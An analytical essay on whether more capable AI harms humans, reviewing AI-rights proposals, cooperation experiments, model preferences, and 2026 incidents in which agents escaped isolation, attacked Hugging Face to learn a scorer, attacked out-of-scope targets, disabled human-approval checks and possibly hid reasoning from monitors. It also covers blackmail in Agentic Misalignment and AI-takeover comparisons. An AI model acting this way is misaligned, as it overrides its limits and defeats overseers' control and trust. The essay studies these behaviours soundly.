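Salib and Goldstein's argument applies least to the most capable systems. They accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They hope this stage is a long way off, because people may keep a comparative advantage in some work even after AIs surpass them at every task. But as the land example shows, a comparative advantage does not by itself make people worth more to an AI than their property. Salib and Goldstein do show that an agent's values alone don't determine how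 much harm it does. An AI with the same goals and capability might fight people under one set of laws and trade with them under another.

### Corporations

People already live with corporations, which are powerful agents whose goals are not human goals. Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the basic argument for existential risk. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and a large corporation can do far more than any individual. The argument then seems to imply that corporations will take control of the future and ruin it, which hardly anybody believes. Grace suggests that corporations may be safer because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough. If so, anyone making the original argument needs to state that reason and show that AI systems are different in that respect.

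Corporations are also a good test of what extra capability does, because a company can get better at making its product, which helps customers, or at removing their alternatives, which hurts them. Suppose shoe companies' only goal is profit, and the number of pairs people buy is 10 minus the price. If there are many companies and a pair costs 6 to make, competition pushes the price down to 6. If they all learn to make shoes for 4, the price falls to 4. Even a company with no competitors would pass on part of the saving, lowering its most profitable price from 8 to 7. But if one of many competing companies learns to make shoes for 4 and also drives out the others, the price rises from 6 to 7.

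Some companies have done worse things than charge high prices for shoes. The English East India Company had its own army and took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765. It kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1770, while a great many people starved. Being made up of people was not enough to make the company safe. The main difference between it and a modern shoe company was that the people it harmed could do very little about it.

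Salib and Goldstein cite corporations as a precedent for their proposal, since almost every legal system already lets these non-human agents sign contracts and own property. But corporations are easier to restrain than an AI might be, because they need employees, who can resign or report them, and courts can seize their assets. A company run entirely by AI systems would not need human employees. If it could also hide its assets or defend them by force, it would be less like an ordinary company and more like the East India Company, which had its own army.

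Grace is more doubtful than Salib and Goldstein that giving AI systems rights would make people safer. She points out that much of a person's power comes from their place in society. An AI that cannot own property, earn wages or hold office would find it much harder to gain power, and its owners would receive the money from its work. She thinks AI systems without rights are safer because they have fewer resources to use against us, while Salib and Goldstein think such systems are more dangerous because they have less to lose from conflict. Both views could be right about different systems. Denying an AI rights carries little risk for people if they can reliably switch it off. If they can't, it may be wiser to grant it rights so that it benefits from keeping the peace.

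### Experiments with social dilemmas and bargaining

In experiments, more capable agents have cooperated less in some situations and more in others. Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of simple agents to play two games. In one, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Agents with larger neural networks used the beam more. In the other game, the agents played wolves hunting the same prey and earned more if they were close together when one of them caught it. Agents with larger networks hunted together more.

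The larger networks seem to have learned whichever behaviour was harder and earned more reward. In one game this was hostile, aiming a beam at a moving rival, which is harder than collecting apples. In the other it was cooperative, hunting as a pack, which is harder than hunting alone. These networks were tiny by modern standards, so the study is now mostly of historical interest, but it is a clear case of the same increase in capability having opposite effects.

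More recent studies have tested language models in public-goods games, where each player can keep their points or put some into a common pot. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and the pot doubles before they share it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 200 points. But a player gets back only 50 of every 100 points she puts in, so she always does better by keeping her points and sharing what the others put in.

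*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than models that answered directly, and that groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), models could choose whether to join a group that could punish players for not contributing. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models cooperated poorly there, while some ordinary models kept cooperating at a high level.

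Better reasoning left the group worse off, which appears to support the harm claim, but it is unclear whether the models' choices reflected a preference for points. A model trained on text about these games may treat them as exam questions and give the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing. The other players were also language models, so no human lost anything. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones.

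Bargaining is a more direct test, because a stronger negotiator can take money from a weaker one. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models buy and sell consumer goods on behalf of simulated customers and merchants. Some models got much better deals than others, and some made costly mistakes, such as going over budget or agreeing to an unreasonable price.

Whether a person loses by facing a better negotiator depends on what else the negotiator can do. Suppose a seller would accept $100 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $200. If they are equally good at bargaining, they might settle on $150, and each gains $50. A much stronger agent working for the seller might sell it for $190. The buyer would still gain $10, but that is $40 less than she would have gained against an equally good negotiator. A capable agent might also find her a better bicycle,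 worth $400 to her, that the seller would accept $100 for. Even if the agent took 80 per cent of the $300 gain for the seller, she would gain $60, which is $10 more than she would have gained from the first bicycle at $150.

The buyer can always come out ahead as long as she can walk away and knows what the bicycle is worth to her. An agent that persuades her to pay $250 for the first bicycle leaves her $50 worse off than if she hadn't traded. She could send an equally capable agent to bargain for her. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. But the buyer's agent would protect her only if it acts in her interest.

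## The goals that advanced AI systems have

A buyer who sends an AI agent to bargain for her needs to know the agent's goals, but its developers can't look them up. They train the system on text and feedback, then infer its goals from what it does. Several sets of goals can fit the same behaviour yet imply different outcomes as the system becomes more capable.

Suppose that a hospital manager asks an AI system to cut waiting times.

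| The system's goal | What it does at first | What changes as it becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
| As much computing power as possible | Cuts waiting times, so that the hospital keeps it running | It eventually takes electricity that the hospital needs |
| Roughly what people who write about hospitals care about | Cuts waiting times without neglecting the sickest patients | Patients usually gain, unless it finds a plan that no human writer ever considered |
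| Whatever the manager tells it to do | Cuts waiting times as instructed | Patients gain if the manager's instructions are good for them |
| A low waiting time in the official figures | Cuts waiting times | Patients gain until changing the figures becomes easier than treating people |
| None that lasts | Usually books patients sensibly, but sometimes cancels a clinic for no reason | It makes fewer mistakes, but each one can affect more patients |

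Waiting times fall in every row at first, so the manager could watch the system for months without learning which row she is in.

### Five views of what the systems are after

Bostrom's paperclip-maker and Omohundro's chess robot each pursue one fixed goal without limit, and Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence concern similar systems. If advanced AI is like this, greater capability makes outcomes worse for humans once the AI starts to compete with them for resources. More capable systems that drop an aim when a task ends, or that have unrelated aims in different conversations, would be evidence that advanced AI is not like this. Good behavior is weaker evidence, because a system with such a goal would have a reason to behave well for as long as people could switch it off.

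A more hopeful view is that AI systems absorb their values from the human writing they learn from. Grace's comparison with generated faces suggests this. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) notes that many researchers came to believe that language models could pick up shared norms from enough text. The values of such a system would overlap heavily with human ones, so more capability would usually help people, though the system might still be as dangerous as a human with the same power. It could also absorb something from the swindlers and tyrants people write about. The view would be less plausible if models consistently ranked outcomes in ways that hardly any human writer would.

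Developers tend to present their systems as obedient. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, claims substantial improvements in understanding what users intend. An obedient system ranks outcomes the way the person instructing it does, so whether more capability is good or bad for people depends on what that person wants and how well they express it. Only a system that ignores an instruction it has understood counts against the claim that systems are obedient, since one that misreads an instruction may still be trying to obey.

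Training rewards a system for high scores, so the system may come to pursue the scores themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found a motive of this kind when it investigated a large attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Extra capability would help people until tampering with the scoring became easier than honest work, and might hurt them after that, as in Wang and Huang's conjectured capability trap. An agent that left an easy cheat alone, or did damage that could not affect its score, would be evidence against this view. In a milder version, the system has no interest in scores themselves, but training has taught it a habit of never giving up, which may continue even when there is no reward to gain.

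The last view is that advanced systems will have no stable goals. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) take up a 2023 suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less consistently. The harm claim doesn't strictly apply to a system without goals, because capability here means how well an agent achieves its own goals. Such a system could still hurt people through accidents, which would get worse as people gave it more important work. This view would be less plausible if a system's errors consistently led toward the same outcome, or if it carried a long project through to a single end.

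One system can fit several of these descriptions. It might follow instructions on ordinary tasks but pursue a high score when it gets stuck. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar mix, with no dangerous coherent misaligned goals but limited misalignment that depends on the context.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have anything like a utility function by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each option.

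They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If A's average is 1, B's is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time.

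Utilities described models' choices better when the models were more capable, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

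A system needs fairly coherent preferences to pursue a fixed goal, so these results remove one reason to doubt that an AI system could do so. But a system with consistently kind preferences would pass the same tests. The content of the models' preferences matters more for the harm claim, and the findings on that are mixed.

More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, although a few capable ones were not. Models moderately favored gaining power without coercion, and this did not change with scale. Models also became more alike as they became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learn from much of the same text. These findings fit the view that models absorb human values, since human writing is mostly critical of seizing power by force.

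Other preferences fit it badly. The researchers asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve to the answers, and used it to estimate how many lives in one country a model valued as much as a given number in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Hardly anyone writes down such views, and the same model may deny them if asked directly.

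Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their current preference between two outcomes had reversed. The more capable the model, the less it favored futures in which a strong preference had changed. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same preference. The researchers add that this does not show current models actively resist changes to their values.

All of this evidence consists of answers to questions, and a model could answer consistently while playing a character whose goals it doesn't share. The wording of the questions may also matter. The models had to say which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, so a model's choice could depend on what else it inferred from the news that ten people in some country had survived.

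### Whether errors become more systematic

Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes instead of preferences. They ask how much of a model's error comes from bias, which pushes it the same way every time, and how much from variance, which pushes it in different directions on different attempts:

error = bias² + variance

A bus that always arrives ten minutes late has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. A bus that is ten minutes early half the time and ten minutes late the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first bus and 1 for the second. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should err consistently, like the first bus.

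The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to disconnection. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since this might be because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

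The effect of a model's size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models had more systematic errors on easy questions and more erratic errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In another experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface by moving downhill. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point overall. Their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their erratic error (variance), which suggests that they learned the goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

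A model's incoherence, the share of its total error that comes from variance, can rise even when the model makes fewer random mistakes. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger model has 10 and 20. The larger model's total error is 30 instead of 100, and its variance is half as large. But its incoherence is 67 per cent instead of 40, because its squared bias is smaller by an even greater proportion.

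Averaging several answers also reduces incoherence. If the larger model averages ten independent answers, its variance falls from 20 to 2 while its squared bias stays at 10, so incoherence drops to 17 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern with up to 32 answers. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo them and try again. But agents can correct mistakes in other ways, such as by checking one another's work.

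These results and the growing coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found can both be true, although they look inconsistent. The utilities summarise many choices between two outcomes, each made with a single letter, which leaves a model little room to drift. Repairing software may take dozens of steps, and a small slip at any of them can alter the rest. A model with stable preferences can therefore still fail to act on them consistently over a long task.

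Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion depends on their tasks, which had well-defined correct answers and, they believe, a training objective that matched what people wanted. Where the objective doesn't match, they worry that bias from it will dominate as other errors shrink. An agent with a proxy objective is in this situation. The paper is therefore evidence against a strange new goal appearing by itself, but not against the risk from goals that developers specify badly.

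### What models do when something is in their way

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025; excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) reports experiments on whether models would act against a company as a disloyal employee might. When models had enough autonomy and met an obstacle to their goals, at least some from every major provider tested were willing to do harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributes this behavior to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, which counts against the view that models have no stable goals, at least within a single task.

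The experimenters set up the scenarios so that a model could try to prevent something that was about to happen, and at the time Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Finding the behaviour in every provider's models also doesn't show that more capable models do it more often.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

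The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mostly received impossible tasks because of faults in the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the agents had a general way of producing the right answers within four hours. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed with the method they already had.

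Pursuit of a test score explains the attack better than the other views. Obedience doesn't explain it, since agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. It's also hard to see how agents without stable goals could have worked together on one problem for several days, unless sharing results corrected their individual errors. The reasons the agents gave concerned the test and showed no sign of a larger ambition. But the activity died down only after many of their runs had ended, so its decline doesn't show that they would have stopped once they had passed.

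The pursuit of a high score only partly explains the agents' behavior, though. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs on purpose, to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would do this only if it had nothing to lose, and some did think the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a commenter points out that another agent, which had helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people. Greenblatt found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents may have absorbed some human norms and applied them inconsistently.

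After reading the agents' reasoning, the investigators thought that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. This corrected OpenAI's first account, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test.

That reading could need correction too. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and focused on a single week. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though METR says the report mentions any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the internal model that did most of the work. They also had to use AI systems to read the records, and one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. In one case, the AI reviewer described an agent's deception too favourably.

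### The same two models in opposite order

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared stronger models with weaker ones in September 2026, which METR's investigation had not done. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, along with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, in a simulation with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed targets were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

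Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This is like an employee who knows she needs permission for a doubtful plan but isn't keen to find out whether she has it, so she emails her boss and goes ahead when she gets an out-of-office message.

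The same two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI based one test on the Hugging Face incident, giving a model a difficult or impossible task and the chance to attack targets it was not allowed to attack. Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* accordingly describes Astra as better aligned than Sol.

OpenAI also simulated 54,218 ordinary tasks. The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that these simulations produced 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol. In the cases behind its warnings, Astra read private messages with a password it had found and turned off the requirement for people to approve its actions. It also searched for passwords more often than Sol did.

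| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Went beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| Serious warnings in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary tasks | 73 | 34 |

These results can all be correct. Sol's rate of misconduct ranges from 6.3 to 48 per cent depending on the test, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's cybersecurity tests. A model can behave well in the situations its developers anticipated and badly in others. The tests also measure different things, since OpenAI counted any step beyond the authorised target, whereas AISI's figure is for completed attacks, which take skill.

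OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, despite its good results with GPT-6 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to concern that safeguards may not be enough for future models.

Anthropic has also reported that a more capable model behaved better. *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date". Anthropic's document also says that the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released. Both can be true if a newer model misbehaves less often but does more damage each time. In a made-up example, if an older model does one unit of damage in one of every 1,000 tasks and a newer model does 50 units in one of every 10,000, the newer model's expected damage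 per task is five times as high.

An AI system can become more capable without obviously behaving worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a more capable upgrade to Opus 4.8, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

These reports deserve less weight if the developers could have missed bad behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that evaluators can miss reasoning that a model never writes down, that a model may recognise tests more often than evaluators think, and that many of the evaluators were models from the same family. To measure how often Astra thinks about its grading, OpenAI (2026) looks for such thoughts in the model's written reasoning. The forum post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes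 Next* criticises OpenAI's document and argues that Astra can avoid incriminating itself in this reasoning. If so, some of its good behaviour could be a warning sign.

### Different values, more reach or better detection

The rate at which evaluators see a model do harm is roughly a product of three things:

observed harm = t · s · d

Here t is how often the model tries to do something harmful, s is how often it succeeds when it tries, and d is how often evaluators notice. Observed harm could rise because worse values raise t, greater reach raises s, or better detection raises d.

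Even if evaluators notice everything, the rate of completed attacks alone doesn't show whether a new model does more harm because it tries more often or because it succeeds more often. A model that tries in 10 per cent of runs and succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts does harm in 6 per cent of runs, which is close to Sol's figure. If the next model has the same skill but tries in 48 per cent of runs, it does harm in 29 per cent, which is close to Astra's figure. But harm also rises from 6 to 29 per cent of runs if both models try in 30 per cent of runs and the share of attempts that succeed rises from 20 to 97 per cent.

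Better detection probably accounts for some of the many incidents reported in 2026. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during OpenAI's training since May, according to Greenblatt, though the attack that led to the investigation came in July. Evaluators now know what to look for, and AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it assess Astra. But better detection is a poor explanation for the gap between Sol and Astra in AISI's test, because both models took the same test. And if Astra is better at hiding what it does, as its critic argues, evaluators will see less of its misconduct than they saw of Sol's.

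There is strong evidence that more capable models have greater reach. In later tests, AISI asked models to break into a well-defended simulated network, this time with permission. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. Because the models were doing what AISI had asked, the difference reflects their skill and is not evidence against their values. The test was easier than a real attack would be, since no human defenders were watching and a fault in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It still shows a large gain in capability from Sol to Astra.

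Greater capability can also make a model try more often. A model may never attempt something it can't do, so a lack of attempts doesn't show that its values are against it. AISI found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity of several kinds than the older models, including creating fake identities and posting misleading comments. Astra's values might be worse, or Sol might have done the same if it had been able to think of such a plan and expected it to work.

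Two models' values are easier to compare when both are able to take the opportunity a test offers. OpenAI's test with difficult and impossible tasks comes closer to this, because Sol went out of bounds in nearly half the cases, which shows that it could. Astra's score of zero suggests that its training made it more restrained in such situations. The score would be weaker evidence of this if Astra had practised on similar situations or recognised the test. AISI considers a related problem the main limitation of its own results, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

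In another exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks and found 19 events in which agents acted against real people and organisations outside those networks. OpenAI says that two of the events involved Sol and the rest involved models from another company. This difference would suggest that training matters as well as capability if each company's models had about the same number of runs. Without the number of runs for each model, it is only weak evidence.

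Even a perfect measurement of Sol and Astra would not directly test whether greater capability makes an agent with non-human values more harmful to humans, because OpenAI changed both its model's values and its capability between the two. If Astra's values are closer to human ones than Sol's and it still did more harm in AISI's simulation, its extra capability must have outweighed the improvement in values. The reverse seems to have happened in OpenAI's tests.

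A cleaner comparison would run the same model twice, with more time or computing power the second time. AISI has found that raising these limits makes agents more capable. Raising them doesn't change the values the model learned in training. If the harm claim is true of the model, it should do more harm in the second run.

Something like this happened by accident in July. The agent that set up the main message board had an unsolvable task, and it handed its work to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent organised a significant share of the cheating, and at its busiest it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. If both agents ran on the same model, this is what the harm claim predicts. But the second agent also arrived later, when many other agents were already there to take its instructions, and it had a particular reason to tamper with the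 records because it thought it had already spoiled its own chances.

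## Harm from capable agents that share human values

The only-if claim says that extra capability makes outcomes worse only when an agent's values differ from ours. If a model that shared our values did more harm when run with a larger budget, that would count against the claim. No AI system is known for certain to have human values, so the evidence comes mostly from models and imagined cases. Several of these cases look like counterexamples only when we leave unspecified whose values the agent shares.

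### Faithful agents and a ruined lake

Suppose two villagers fish the same lake, and each has a robot boat that wants exactly what its owner wants. The table lists the first owner's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second boat holds back | Second boat overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **First boat holds back** | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **First boat overfishes** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of two boats gets its owner 1 more by overfishing, whatever the other does. If both boats are competent, they both overfish, and each owner gets 1 instead of the 99 they would have had if neither boat had overfished.

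This is a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game Sourbut and colleagues use to prove their Lemma 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, each principal in their game gets 1 − x/2 if both agents cooperate and x/2 if neither does, so each loses 1 − x when the agents fail to cooperate. Since x can be arbitrarily small, the loss can approach the whole range of possible welfare, even though each agent has its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly. In the lake example, x is 0.02, so the loss is 0.98.

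The lemma uses the best attainable result as its baseline, so it does not refute the only-if claim by itself. The lake example also lets us compare boats of different capability. On Sourbut and colleagues' measure, a boat that always makes the worse choice for its owner has an individual capability of 0, one that chooses by coin toss has 0.5, and one that always makes the better choice has 1. Two boats with capability 0 get their owners 99 each, two with 0.5 get them 50 each on average, and two with 1 get them 1 each. The boats' values are the same in all three cases, and each increase in capability makes both owners poorer.

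Sourbut and colleagues note that greater individual capability never lowers the worst welfare that agents at a given level might produce. This is true of the lake, where the worst case is 1 at every level, but the owners' actual result still falls from 99 to 1. If the boats could make a binding agreement, both would hold back. Sourbut and colleagues remark that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents better at cooperating would not have been in one.

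Lemma 4 proves that the problem can persist even as the agents' interests converge. The proof uses a game called the traveller's dilemma. In a common version, an airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each of them to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. It pays both the lower claim, but if the claims differ, it adds $2 for the traveller who claimed less and takes $2 from the other. If both claim $100, each gets $100, but either could get $101 by claiming $99 instead. The other could then do better by claiming $98, and so on, until both claim $2, which is the only stable result. If the airline allows claims of up to $1,000, the travellers' interests are nearly identical, because their payments still never differ by more than $4, yet perfectly rational agents would still claim $2.

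If both agents cared only about the travellers' total, claiming the maximum would never do worse than any other claim, so both could safely make it. Defending both the harm claim and the only-if claim may require welfare to drop suddenly as soon as values differ from human ones, and here is a small example in which it does.

Even perfect cooperation between agents does not guarantee the best result for the group. Suppose one plan gives Ann 6 and Bob 6, and another gives Ann 9 and Bob 1. Ann's agent has the same preferences as she does but doubles her scores, while Bob's agent keeps his scores unchanged. The agents' total is then 18 for the first plan and 19 for the second. Agents that maximise their total choose the second, which lowers the principals' total from 12 to 10. Sourbut and colleagues prove that fully aligned and fully capable agents always reach a result that cannot be improved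 for one principal without making another worse off, but that they are guaranteed to reach the principals' highest total only if the agents' scales match.

Greater capability can also help people in these games. Lemma 5 describes games in which perfect agents get everyone the best possible result, while agents that make small mistakes may leave everyone with almost nothing.

Whether the lake is a counterexample depends on what it means for an agent to share human values. Each boat shares its owner's values completely, but its ranking of the four outcomes correlates at only about 0.7 with the owners' average welfare. Two boats that wanted the highest total would both hold back. So the only-if claim is false if sharing human values means sharing those of one's own principal. If it means sharing the values of everyone affected, the lake is not a counterexample, because both boats have slightly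 wrong values.

### One person's agent against everyone else

Unlike the villagers, some people want to hurt others. An AI system that obeys a swindler shares a human's values, and more pensioners lose their savings as it becomes more capable. Capability can also make an agent a target for people with other aims. For example, a bank clerk who learns the combination of the safe becomes worth threatening even if she is entirely loyal to the bank, so knowing it leaves both her and the bank worse off.

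The same problem is more serious when the principal is a ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families of its own police may not last long. A ruler whose AI systems did the policing and fighting would not have these worries, so systems that served him better might leave everyone else worse off.

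In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He expects AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human does. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers can watch an AI system throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour.

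However, the comparison is between the humans and the AI systems that would actually seize power, and both groups probably have worse values than average. Davidson thinks this adjustment could hurt the case for AI more, because nobody knows much about what future systems will value. In an example with invented numbers, scores measure how good an agent's values are for people. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, which reflects the greater uncertainty about their values. If only agents scoring below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average −2.4 and the AI systems average −3.6.

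Davidson then doubts that agents that seize power differ from others mainly in having bad values. Respect for law and for other people's choices may matter more, and training could fail to instil that respect in an AI system but still give it fairly decent goals. The people most likely to seize power, however, may be unusually callous or vengeful, and he thinks they are more likely than an AI to be cruel for the sake of it. But a dictator who already has everything may have less reason to mistreat anyone.

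Davidson's argument relies on how well models behaved in early 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He did foresee a weakness here, warning that future systems will spend much more of their training on automated tasks with automated scoring, which rewards completing tasks rather than kindness. A commenter on the essay's forum version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

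Whichever kind of agent is worse on average, an agent with human values can be worse than one with non-human values in a particular case. An AI that faithfully serves a sadist shares more of one human's values than an AI with odd but harmless tastes, but most people would rather live under the second. So if "human values" means the values of at least one human, it is false that a more capable agent makes outcomes worse for humans only if its values are non-human.

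Humanity may not have a single ranking of outcomes, which is a problem for defenders of the claim who can say that they meant the values of humanity. Suppose a town has to choose between a port, a park and houses. A third of the people rank the port first, then the park, then the houses. Another third rank the park first, then the houses, then the port. The rest rank the houses first, then the port, then the park. Two-thirds then prefer the port to the park, the park to the houses, and the houses to the port. Whichever one an AI system builds, a majority would have preferred one of the others, so there is no consistent majority ranking for the system to share.

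Ranking outcomes by total welfare avoids such circles, provided that we can compare one person's gains with another's. But an AI that knocks down a widow's house because a road would add slightly more to the total fully shares that ranking, and its competence is disastrous for her. So the only-if claim needs a stated ranking, except for outcomes like extinction. An agent that serves one person against others will usually depart from any ranking that counts the others.

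### Power without foresight

An agent might share everyone's values and still do harm by mistake. Suppose a planner wants exactly what the people of her valley want and is sure that a dam would help. In fact, the dam has a 60 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of bringing a loss of 20.

| The planner has | Average result for the valley |
|---|---|
| No power to build the dam | 0 |
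| The power to build it and misplaced certainty | −2 |
| The power to build it and a correct view of the odds | 0 |
| The power to build it and advance knowledge of how it will turn out | 6 |

One argument that giving an AI more power alone would make people worse off compares it with well-meaning dictators. Most people achieve little by themselves, and their good and bad actions tend to cancel out, whereas a dictator's misunderstanding affects a whole country. Examples include Stalin's collectivisation of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalisation of industries. On this view, it would be a mistake to make even a kind friend ten times as intelligent, because she would act more effectively on whatever she had got slightly wrong.

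Probably not all of these rulers were well-meaning, since collectivisation also brought the Soviet peasantry under the state's control. More importantly, they gained power without gaining intelligence. A friend who became ten times as intelligent would be better at predicting the results of her plans, and she could notice a failing policy sooner than a dictator surrounded by flatterers. If more intelligence is dangerous, people might also have reason to want duller friends, since it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. Some defenders of the comparison accept that duller would be safer because chimpanzees are in no danger of wiping themselves out, but chimpanzees also can't protect themselves from disease by making vaccines.

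In the correlation model, r can also measure how closely an agent's forecasts match what happens, which helps to show when foresight keeps up with power. An agent with human values whose forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the truth does exactly as much harm as a perfect forecaster whose values correlate at 0.5 with ours, and no one could tell the two apart from the results alone.

The poor forecaster and the agent with different values would respond differently to learning about the problem, though. With 1,000 options, the one that looks best to the poor forecaster appears to be worth 3.24 but is really worth 1.62 on average, which is less than the status quo's value of 2. If the forecaster knows how unreliable its forecasts are and can decline to act, it will leave things alone. The agent with different values has no such reason to hold back. So the forecaster's harm comes more from overconfidence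 than from ignorance, and it is not obvious that overconfidence shrinks as intelligence grows.

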